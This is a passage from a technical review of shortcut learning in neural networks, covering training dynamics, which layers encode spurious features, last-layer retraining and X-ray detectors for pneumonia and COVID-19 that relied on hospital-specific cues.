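where η is the learning rate and θ is the size of the initial weights. Both grow like savings with compound interest, but the spurious weight also gets a fixed deposit at each step that is $\sqrt{d}$ times larger. With 10,000 inputs, that is 100 times larger. By the end of this phase, the network's answer for almost every example is just the value of the spurious input.

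Phase II takes up most of the training, and in it the spurious feature suppresses the signal. Some simplified equations for a single neuron, which LaBonte and Muthukumar also provide, show how. Let $e_{\text{fit}}$ be the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer when the spurious input is right, and $e_{\text{exc}}$ the same probability for the exceptions. The two features then grow in proportion to

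$$\text{spurious: } (1-\lambda)\,e_{\text{fit}} - \lambda\,e_{\text{exc}} \qquad\qquad \text{signal: } (1-\lambda)\,e_{\text{fit}} + \lambda\,e_{\text{exc}}$$

All examples favour the signal, while the exceptions count against the spurious feature. At the start, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 50% in both ordinary cases and exceptions, so the value for the signal is 0.5. The spurious feature stops growing when its two terms are equal. With 5% exceptions, this happens when the probability of the wrong answer is 5% in ordinary cases and 95% in the exceptions, and the value for the signal has fallen to 0.095. With 1% exceptions, it falls to about 0.02. The network is already confident about nearly all the data, so there is little error left to learn XOR from.

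A large spurious weight also directly limits what a neuron can learn about XOR. A neuron can learn a row of the XOR table only if the two true inputs determine whether its output is above zero. If the output is above zero for all four rows, the rows' effects cancel out, as they did for the single inputs. Once the spurious weight is large enough, the spurious input determines whether the output is above zero, and the neuron learns almost nothing about XOR.

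### What the theorem covers

According to the theorem, as the number of inputs grows, the trained network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious input predicts the correct label and 0% on the exceptions, with probability approaching 1. The network reaches this state after seeing roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious input.

The proof requires a small learning rate, small initial weights, large batches and a network that is neither too narrow nor too wide. Its most restrictive assumption is that the share of exceptions is far below 1/log(*d*), where *d* is the number of inputs, and so shrinks as *d* grows. This threshold falls slowly, from about 0.22 for 100 inputs to 0.07 for a million, but a fixed share of 5% would eventually exceed it. Only Phase II depends on this assumption, and the proof that the spurious feature takes an early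 lead also holds for a fixed share of exceptions.

For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and the simplified equations but no full proof. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, the network learned XOR when exceptions were common enough, and several neurons picked it up around step 500. The network also kept the spurious feature, with separate groups of neurons computing the two features. In the simplified equations, the XOR signal always overtakes the spurious feature eventually, but it grows about four times more slowly with 1% exceptions than with 10%, and almost 30 times more slowly with 0.1%.

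Earlier experiments suggest the same. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained two-layer networks on parity problems, which extend XOR to more inputs. They changed how hard the core and spurious features were to learn by varying the number of inputs in each. Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. Training time changed little with the strength of the correlation up to a threshold, then rose steeply. With unlimited new data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at a correlation strength of 0.99. With limited data, slower learning led to worse final results.

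### Memorising the exceptions

Most training reuses the same examples many times, so a network can also handle exceptions by memorising them. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, trained a linear model on data where a spurious feature was right 90% of the time and five times as strong as the core feature. The model learned the spurious feature first. To fit the exceptions, it then had to rely on the core feature, as in the two-weight example above, and it classified new exceptions correctly.

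The team then added random inputs that were different for every example. This time the model used them to memorise the exceptions. Its training loss fell to zero, so no error was left to push it towards the core feature, and it misclassified new exceptions.

Memorisation is one reason training can fail to correct a network's reliance on a spurious feature, but not the only one. Bayat and colleagues conclude that spurious features do not always cause failure by themselves, but do so in combination with memorisation, which fits their linear model. The XOR network, however, fails without memorising anything, because the exceptions are too rare to correct it in the time available.

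### Do larger networks rely more on spurious patterns?

If memorising the exceptions stops the correction, larger networks might do worse, since they can memorise more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested this on two collections of photographs. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and most of the blond people are women. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the birds appear against a matching background. The team divided each collection into four groups, such as blond men and blond women, and measured the error rate in the group where it was highest.

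On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted all the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend towards solutions that require little memorisation. Among the 1,000 patients at the first hospital, the rule "portable means sick" is wrong for 50, while the signs in the lungs are wrong for 150. A network that fits all the training data must therefore memorise 50 patients if it relies on the machine and 150 if it relies on the lungs. In their simulations, larger models did worse on the exceptions only when the spurious pattern held for most examples and was also a clearer signal than the core feature.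 They proved a version of this for a linear model in an extreme case, where the pattern holds for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples.

These results depend on the team's use of reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by a weight so that every group counts equally. A small network cannot memorise the blond men, so when they count as much as the other groups, it has to find features that work for them. A large network can memorise them, and once its loss on them is close to zero, multiplying that loss has little effect. Without reweighting, the worst-group error was high at every size. The experiment therefore shows that a large network can undo the benefit of reweighting, not that size itself makes a network rely on spurious patterns.

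The team also discarded data until all groups were the same size, which left only 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%. This supports their explanation, because with equal groups a shortcut no longer reduces the number of examples to memorise.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training without reweighting in several types of image and language networks. Larger networks never did worse on the worst group. Size made no difference when the networks started from random weights, but among networks pre-trained on another large dataset, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on a language task. On Waterbirds, a pre-trained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. These results count against a general rule that larger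 networks are worse, though they are consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that ordinary training was poor at every size.

Later work also found that the training method matters. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) used pre-trained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. They balanced the classes, for example blond and non-blond, but not the groups within them. With a suitable balancing method, increasing network size improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points among networks that fitted all the training data, and by up to 40 points among networks that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing size either made no difference to worst-group accuracy or reduced it.

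On CelebA, repeating examples from the smaller class made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted to the few blond men, whose photographs appeared again and again in training. This fits the idea that memorisation prevents networks from correcting their reliance on the misleading pattern.

The theoretical results are also mixed. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, proved that larger models always do better on the minority in one kind of regression, where the network's first layer stays fixed at random values. In a purely linear model, they found that greater size could worsen results for the minority. However, in their setting the inputs look the same for both groups, and only the relationship between input and answer differs. The result has limited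 bearing on spurious patterns because the inputs contain no shortcut, such as a background or X-ray machine.

Choosing a smaller network does not reliably prevent this either, and simpler COVID-19 detectors failed as badly as deep ones. Held-out scores are an unreliable guide to the right size, since *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that avoiding a spurious pattern can mean scoring worse on data from the same source.

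### What the small models leave out

The networks in these proofs differ from large modern ones. The XOR proof, for example, covers a two-layer network with inputs that are either +1 or −1, one true signal and one shortcut. Real images contain many true signals and many shortcuts, and when training time and data are limited, it matters which ones a network learns first.

The proofs also assume SGD, while developers usually train large models with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. In the two-weight example, SGD initially raises the spurious weight 2.7 times as fast as the core weight. Adam's first step would raise both equally, because it uses only the sign of each gradient. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified version of Adam learns two useful features in a setting where gradient descent learns only the simpler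 one. Adam also gave better results than SGD in the paper's experiments on six datasets with spurious patterns, including CelebA and Waterbirds.

Learning features more evenly does not always help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer method that learns features at more similar rates, on images of digits with a spurious pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but SGD did better when it was faint, because the digit was then the stronger feature and SGD concentrated on it.

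Pre-training may matter more than any of this. The XOR network learns the shortcut faster at first because it starts from random weights and has to learn the true signal almost from scratch. A network pre-trained on millions of photographs already has features that respond to the shapes of birds, which would reduce the shortcut's early advantage. This may explain why larger networks did better on Waterbirds only when they were pre-trained.

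## Which layers hold the pattern

Experiments on image networks have found no single layer that holds a spurious pattern. If there were one, correcting only that layer would be the simplest repair. Instead, the pattern enters over several layers, and much of the harm occurs in later layers, where the network stops using the core features. Researchers still disagree about whether replacing the last layer is enough to undo that harm.

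### What early and late layers compute

In a convolutional network, each neuron in the first layer responds to a small patch of the image, which is 3 pixels wide if the filters cover 3 by 3 pixels. A neuron in the second layer combines neighbouring neurons from the first, so it responds to an area 5 pixels wide, and after ten such layers the area is 21 pixels wide. Most networks also shrink the image between layers, which makes the area grow much faster. Early layers can therefore detect edges, colours and fine texture, while later ones can respond to a wing or a whole bird. In a vision transformer, however, every part of the image can exchange information with every other part from the first layer.

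The layer where a spurious pattern first becomes usable depends on how much computation it takes to detect. Detecting scanner grain in an image requires comparing neighbouring pixels, while a printed marker requires recognising a shape, and a person's sex in a photograph requires combining many shapes.

A layer can also spread one concept over many neurons, because the next layer works with weighted sums of their outputs. Suppose one number describes the bird in an image and another describes the background. One neuron outputs bird plus background, and another outputs bird minus background. The next layer can recover the bird number exactly by adding the two outputs and halving the result, or the background number by subtracting them and halving. Deleting one neuron would leave the two concepts mixed in the other, but changing the next layer's weights could remove the background's influence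 completely. Many such mixtures give the same loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor giving each concept its own neuron.

### Training some blocks on clean data

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the errors that a shortcut causes. They planted shortcuts in three image datasets. In CIFAR-10, they blended a handwritten digit into the upper-left corner of each photograph, using a different digit for each class. In Waterbirds, they put the birds on backgrounds that matched their habitats. In CelebA, they did not alter the photographs but chose them so that nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men.

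Each collection also had a clean version, in which the digit, background or person's sex did not help predict the answer. To make the skewed version, the team replaced either 15 of every 16 clean images or 127 of every 128 with matching ones. The results below come from the harsher setting, 127 of every 128, and from the more visible of two digit strengths.

The team used three convolutional architectures of different generations (VGG-11, ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-T) and a small vision transformer (DeiT-Ti). They divided each network into six blocks. The first is the initial layer, and the last is the final layer, which turns the features into a score for each class. Most of the networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet.

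All of the networks learned the shortcuts. When tested on clean images, ResNet18 had an error rate of 4.3% after clean training on CIFAR-10 and 25.3% after training with the digits. On Waterbirds its error rose from 2.1% to 18.2%, and on CelebA from 5.9% to 19.4%. VGG-11 did worst with the digits, its error rising from 7.2% to 52.4%.

To find out which blocks were responsible, Tsoy and Konstantinov needed networks in which some blocks had learned from clean images and others from skewed ones. They trained two networks side by side because blocks from separately trained networks might not fit together, and a block trained after the rest have finished learns under different conditions.

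Both networks start with the same weights. At each step, the first learns from a batch of clean images and the second from a skewed version of the same batch. Certain blocks from the first network then replace the corresponding blocks in the second, erasing whatever the second had just learned there. The second network's remaining blocks learn only from skewed images, but they adapt throughout training to neighbours that learned from clean ones. Reversing the roles gives the opposite combination.

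### Splitting the added error

The simplest division is between the last layer and everything before it. Let *E* be the error on clean test images, with two letters to show the training data: the first for the earlier blocks and the second for the last layer, *c* for clean and *s* for skewed. The error that the shortcut adds is $E_{ss} - E_{cc}$, which can be split in two ways:

$$E_{ss} - E_{cc} = \underbrace{(E_{ss} - E_{cs})}_{\text{encoding}} + \underbrace{(E_{cs} - E_{cc})}_{\text{underuse}}$$

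$$E_{ss} - E_{cc} = \underbrace{(E_{sc} - E_{cc})}_{\text{forgetting}} + \underbrace{(E_{ss} - E_{sc})}_{\text{amplification}}$$

Both last layers in the encoding term were trained on skewed images, so any difference in error comes from the earlier blocks. The term measures how much those blocks lead the last layer to rely on the spurious feature. The underuse term measures the last layer's failure to use core features that clean earlier blocks supply.

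In the forgetting term, both last layers learned from clean images, so any remaining error comes from earlier blocks that no longer supply the core features properly. Amplification is the extra error from a last layer that gives the spurious feature too much weight. Encoding and forgetting belong to different splits, so they are not shares of one total.

For ResNet18 and the planted digits, the paper's percentages imply the following error rates.

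| Earlier blocks | Last layer trained on clean images | Last layer trained on skewed images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 4.3% | about 4.3% |
| Trained on skewed images | about 9% | 25.3% |

When the earlier blocks had learned from images in which the digits were unrelated to the class, the last layer hardly used the digits, even though they matched the class in nearly all of its own training images. The earlier blocks presumably passed on little information about the digits. By this measure, encoding accounts for practically all of the 21 added percentage points.

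With skewed earlier blocks, a clean last layer reduced the error from 25.3% to about 9%, still twice that of the fully clean network. Forgetting in the earlier blocks accounts for the remaining 5-point gap.

### Why the blocks' shares do not add up

Tsoy and Konstantinov first examined one block at a time. To measure a block's share of encoding, they took only that block from the clean network, trained the other five on skewed images, and checked how far the error fell. For forgetting, they took only that block from the skewed network, trained the others on clean images, and checked how far the error rose. The table gives each block's share as a percentage of the added error for CIFAR-10 with digits, and the sum of the six shares.

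| Measure | Network | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Last | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | DeiT-Ti | 0.1 | 33.5 | 42.9 | 48.8 | 25.4 | 0.1 | 151 |
| Encoding | ResNet18 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 16.9 | 46.1 | 66.0 | 2.7 | 144 |
| Encoding | VGG-11 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 12.0 | 53.0 | 39.8 | 4.1 | 108 |
| Encoding | ConvNeXt-T | −1.9 | 4.5 | 13.2 | 76.4 | 44.1 | 0.1 | 136 |
| Forgetting | DeiT-Ti | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 3 |
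| Forgetting | ResNet18 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 11 |
| Forgetting | VGG-11 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 21 |
| Forgetting | ConvNeXt-T | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 3 |

No block reaches 100% on either measure. The encoding shares add up to more than 100%, probably because information about the digit has to pass through several blocks in turn. A single clean block that fails to pass it on can disrupt much of the shortcut, so the same prevented errors count toward several blocks' shares. The forgetting shares add up to far less than 100%, apparently because the five clean blocks can learn to compensate when only one block has lost something.

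In CelebA, a clean block could even increase the error. When VGG-11 had a clean fifth block and skewed blocks everywhere else, its error on clean images was 32.5%, compared with 21.3% when every block was skewed. That gives the fifth block an encoding share of −73%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that this block was badly suited to carrying the shortcut, and that the other blocks mixed the core and spurious features to get the shortcut through it.

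### Encoding comes before forgetting

Because the blocks interact, the team ran a second test that started at the input and added one block at a time. They measured how much each block raised the combined share of all the blocks so far. These increases add up to about 100% by construction. The table shows them for two of the four architectures.

| Measure and shortcut | Network | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Last |
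|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, digits | ResNet18 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, digits | DeiT-Ti | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, backgrounds | ResNet18 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding, backgrounds | DeiT-Ti | 1.2 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Encoding, sex | ResNet18 | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Encoding, sex | DeiT-Ti | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 58.9 | 7.2 |
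| Forgetting, digits | ResNet18 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, digits | DeiT-Ti | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 80.6 |
| Forgetting, backgrounds | ResNet18 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Forgetting, backgrounds | DeiT-Ti | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 23.0 | 68.6 |
| Forgetting, sex | ResNet18 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |
| Forgetting, sex | DeiT-Ti | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 84.7 |

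The paper concludes that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forget the core one. In every row, the encoding comes before the forgetting, but it can still happen late in the network. The transformer encoded the digits mainly in its second and third blocks, whereas all four architectures did about 60% of their encoding of sex in the fifth of six blocks. The first layer contributed little in any of these pre-trained networks.

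Where networks encoded the pattern varied mainly with the dataset, which explained 45.7% of the variation, and the architecture, which explained 26.3%. For forgetting, the training algorithm and the frequency of the skew mattered more. When training started from random weights, ResNet18's error with the digits was 48.4%, almost twice that of the pre-trained version, and the transformer's first block did 23.7% of the encoding instead of 1.1%.

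The team then tried to reduce the shortcut's effect by changing how fast particular blocks learned, or by freezing all but one of them. The encoding and forgetting shares helped predict which changes worked, but not the effect of stronger or weaker regularisation. A developer who freezes the same layers in every network will therefore often pick the wrong ones.

### Background sounds in the first layer

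A study of sound recordings seems to contradict the finding that the first layer matters little. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, mixed sounds such as coughs with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells, and kept 16,378 of the mixtures. Their networks had to recognise new types of sound from one or five labelled examples of each class. In the matched test, the new clips had the same backgrounds as the examples, while in the mismatched test a clip could have a background that went with a different class.

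The team attached four classification methods to the intermediate stages of two networks. In a small network with four convolutional layers, the methods lost between 4.9 and 7.7 percentage points of accuracy on mismatched clips when they used only the first layer's activations and five examples. In ResNet12, a deeper network, they lost between 5.4 and 8.2 points after the first block. At the final layer, three methods lost about 10 points. The fourth, which compares small parts of the recordings instead of whole clips, lost only 5.7.

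With one example of each class, the losses after ResNet12's first block were much smaller, between 0.1 and 2.8 points. Abu Ayoub and colleagues say this is because more examples strengthen the reliance on backgrounds. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the smaller network the losses were about as large with one example as with five.

These results are compatible with those of Tsoy and Konstantinov, because the two teams measured different things. The audio study shows that the background affects the activations from the first layer on. Two clips with the same church bells are already similar as inputs, so even an early layer that has learned nothing about bells would do better on matched clips. Tsoy and Konstantinov compared blocks trained on clean and skewed data, which isolates what a block learned from the shortcut.

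In the audio networks, one pattern was also spread over a whole layer. A layer's activations form a vector, which has a length and a direction. In one version of the small network, adding a background sound reduced the average length from 83.3 to 58.7 but hardly changed the direction. The direction's similarity to the average for the same sound without a background fell only from 0.938 to 0.928, where 1 means an identical direction. The activations therefore shrank roughly in proportion across the layer, and no single "background neuron" was responsible. In ResNet12, the background also affected the direction.

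### Diffuse noise and local marks

The kind of mark matters even within one image collection. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained ResNet18 networks to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. They left one set of images unchanged. In the others, they planted either faint noise over the whole image, like the trace of a particular scanner, or a small square, like a hospital tag. The planted mark matched the diagnosis in every training image.

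After training, they attached a simple classifier, called a probe, to each intermediate layer and measured how confidently it predicted the diagnosis. For an output *f(x)* between 0 and 1, confidence is the distance from complete uncertainty, $|f(x) - 0.5|$. Compared with the network trained on unchanged images, the network trained with noise was extremely overconfident from its earliest layers. The network trained with squares became highly overconfident only in later layers. The noise probably had an earlier effect because it consists of low-level features, which a network can detect with almost no processing.

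These results fit those of Tsoy and Konstantinov, whose networks encoded a digit in the corner earlier than they encoded a person's sex. They also suggest why changing only the network's output may be too late. In Boland and colleagues' repair method, a network trained on clean images guides another network. For X-rays with noise, the method gave an AUC of 0.69 when it acted on five intermediate layers as well as the output, but 0.61 when it acted on the output alone.

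### Scoring individual neurons

Some neurons within a layer might encode only the spurious pattern, even if no whole layer does. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) tested this with a "neuron spurious score" on photographs of skin lesions. Coloured calibration patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones, so a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign.

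For each neuron in the layer before the last, the team made a saliency map of the image areas that affect it most, and kept only the areas above a threshold. The score is the share of those areas that falls on the spurious feature, averaged over *N* images:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\text{area that neuron } i \text{ responds to and that lies on the patch in image } j}{\text{area that neuron } i \text{ responds to in image } j}$$

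If a neuron responds to 100 pixels of an image and 70 of them lie on the patch, its score for that image is 0.7.

Over 50 photographs, the average scores of ResNet18's neurons ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons focused on the patch and others on the lesion, but many fell in between and switched between the two depending on the image. When the team disconnected the neurons that scored above 0.7, accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch, the group the shortcut harms most, rose only from 37% to 40%. In a vision transformer, the average score was 0.23, and the team could not find a clear set of patch neurons.

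Intermediate scores are ambiguous because, as Le and colleagues acknowledge, a coarse saliency map can make a specialised neuron look mixed. A second experiment gives better evidence of mixing. They searched the whole ResNet18 for connections that encoded the patch and removed them. Accuracy became almost the same with and without a patch, so the search had found the right connections. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, which suggests that some of the removed connections also helped recognise cancer.

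### The case for replacing only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this searching is unnecessary because ordinary training usually learns the core features well, and the last layer then gives too much weight to the spurious ones. They train the network as usual, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which the spurious pattern doesn't hold. In the example of the two mixed neurons, this means changing the weights so that the background cancels out.

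Their first evidence comes from an experiment with pre-trained ResNet-50 networks and pictures of birds. They trained the networks on data with different degrees of correlation between bird and background, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds cut out and placed on a plain grey background. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group.

| Training images | Test on birds with backgrounds | Test on birds against grey |
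|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds against grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never saw a water bird on land during training. It misclassified most birds in the worst group, yet it did almost as well as the other networks when the background was removed. It must have had usable features for birds, although they may have come from ImageNet rather than from this training.

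To rule out the effect of pre-training, the team also used pictures with a simple spurious half and a harder core half, as in Harshay Shah's experiment with digits and vehicles. When the spurious half always matched the answer, the networks got every example in the worst group wrong. Even so, a new classifier trained on the last convolutional layer's features could identify the core half well when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. When the spurious half matched the answer 95% or 99% of the time, the new classifier also identified vehicles with close to the best possible accuracy.

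Kirichenko and colleagues say the core feature can be recovered if the correlation is below 100% or the core feature is not too much more complicated than the spurious one. Neither condition held for images that paired photographs of vehicles with digits that always matched the label.

Le and colleagues tried the same remedy on their networks, and it worked much better than disconnecting neurons. It raised ResNet18's accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to 71%, although average accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. The average neuron spurious score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39, because the new last layer combined the neurons differently but left the information about the patch in them. Pruning connections throughout the network raised accuracy on the same lesions to a similar level, 73%, and cut the average score to 0.18.

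*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that retraining the last layer also requires a set of images with equal numbers from every group, so someone has to know what the spurious pattern is. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining brought no improvement when the held-out images had the same imbalance as the training images, although some earlier results had suggested that any held-out images would do. Methods that seemed to work without balanced groups turned out to be balancing them indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the network got wrong.

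### What would settle the disagreement

Tsoy and Konstantinov's figures partly support replacing the last layer. They describe the last layer as the main site of forgetting, but they define its share as the part of the added error that disappears when only that layer learns from clean images. This share was between 67% and 88% across all four pre-trained architectures and three shortcuts, so most of the harm could be repaired at the last layer.

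A clean last layer can still leave serious error. ResNet18's error on Waterbirds would be about 7%, compared with 2.1% for the fully clean network, and VGG-11's error on the planted digits would be about 18%, compared with 7.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues' method may leave more error than this, since it has only a small set to learn from, while the clean last layer was trained alongside the rest of the network on a full-sized clean dataset.

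One side also tested birds against plain grey, which removes the misleading background altogether, whereas Tsoy and Konstantinov left a random background in the picture. Boland and colleagues' X-ray results show that removing the shortcut doesn't always reveal a working alternative. On X-rays without any planted marks, the network trained with noise had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, compared with 0.70 for the one trained with squares in random places and 0.75 for the one trained on unchanged images. The network trained with noise might still have contained features for a collapsed lung, but its last layer could not use them.

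A fair comparison would train three classifiers on the same balanced images. The first would use only the last-layer features of a network trained on skewed data, the second would use features from all of that network's layers, and the third would be a whole network trained on the balanced images from the start. If the first does as well as the third, the core features reached the last layer. If only the second does, the network learned them but lost them before the last layer. If neither does, the network never learned them properly. The comparison would have to include networks without pre-training and datasets with very few exceptions to the spurious pattern, since the core features are most at risk in those cases.

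In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) selected features from all layers of a network and trained a new classifier on them. This significantly improved accuracy for the worst group on several standard datasets. They also note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer.

Researchers also disagree about the information about the shortcut that stays in the network after a repair. A probe can detect this information even if the network doesn't use it, a limitation that also applied to the explanation of the knee X-rays. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the answer. In skin-cancer networks with planted marks, the method detected the shortcuts where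 other methods raised false alarms. It also compares these shares from layer to layer to separate concepts that drive the prediction from those that are only present. A more direct check is to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as researchers have done with language models.

Leftover information about the patch or the scanner is harmless as long as the last layer gives it no weight. But if a hospital later retrains that layer on its own unbalanced records, the layer can use those features because the earlier layers still compute them.

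## COVID-19 detectors that read the marks on the X-ray

Boland and colleagues planted the marks in their chest X-rays, but ordinary X-rays have marks too. A technician usually places a letter or metal token near one corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Hospitals use different tokens, and some hospitals see far more sick patients than others, so the token can help predict disease.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

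In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks trained on X-rays from one hospital work on X-rays from another. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The table gives its AUC for detecting pneumonia on new images.

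| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on images from a single hospital did worse at the other. Their scores did not drop significantly in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise. The score of the network trained on images from both hospitals did drop significantly there, from 0.931 to 0.815.

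The 0.931 looks odd, because the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves of the pooled test. The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test therefore came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other images did. If a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, its AUC is

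$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.92 - 0.20) = 0.86$$

where *p* is Mount Sinai's share of the pneumonia cases and *q* is its share of the other images. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

The team trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The side marker was a strong clue, but the network didn't seem to need it. The team divided the last convolutional layer's output into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. That figure may overstate how widely the clues are spread, because neurons so late in a network respond to a much larger area than their own region, so some may have picked up the marker from a distance.

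The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that varied how common pneumonia was among the patients from each hospital. The team put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
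| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network did better on the internal test and tended to do worse in Indiana. Zech and colleagues point out that this is not overfitting in the usual sense. They calculated every score on held-out images and stopped training when performance on a validation set stopped improving.

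### Building the worst case

When COVID-19 arrived, researchers who wanted to detect it on X-rays had few positive images. Many took them from a public GitHub collection of pictures from scientific papers and other online sources, and added negative images from a large older archive. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined detectors trained on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

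"AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal" uses two datasets. Dataset I follows the common approach of combining images from separate sources, with 408 from the GitHub collection and 112,120 from the same NIH archive that Zech and colleagues used. The NIH images date from 1992 to 2015, so none of them can show COVID-19. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain and were published by the same research team. But its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals, while its 96,270 negative images came from a single hospital and a different period.

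DeGrave and colleagues call this "near worst-case" confounding, because any consistent difference between the sources almost perfectly predicts the diagnosis. In Dataset I, labeling every GitHub image positive would correctly identify all 312 COVID-19 images and mislabel only 96 of more than 112,000 negative images, for an AUC of 0.9996. In Dataset II, the sources are more alike, but an image's source always matches its diagnosis.

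A popular remedy for confounding is to train a network so that the source of an image can't be predicted from its features. This also fails when the source and the diagnosis always coincide, as they do here, because removing information about the source removes information about the diagnosis.

The team trained DenseNet-121 on each dataset and tested it on both. When trained on Dataset I, the model had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on Dataset II. When trained on Dataset II, it had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out images and 0.70 on Dataset I. The team describes the first drop as a loss of half the model's performance, which is about right if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, wrote in its announcement that accuracy had halved, but these figures are AUCs, not accuracies.

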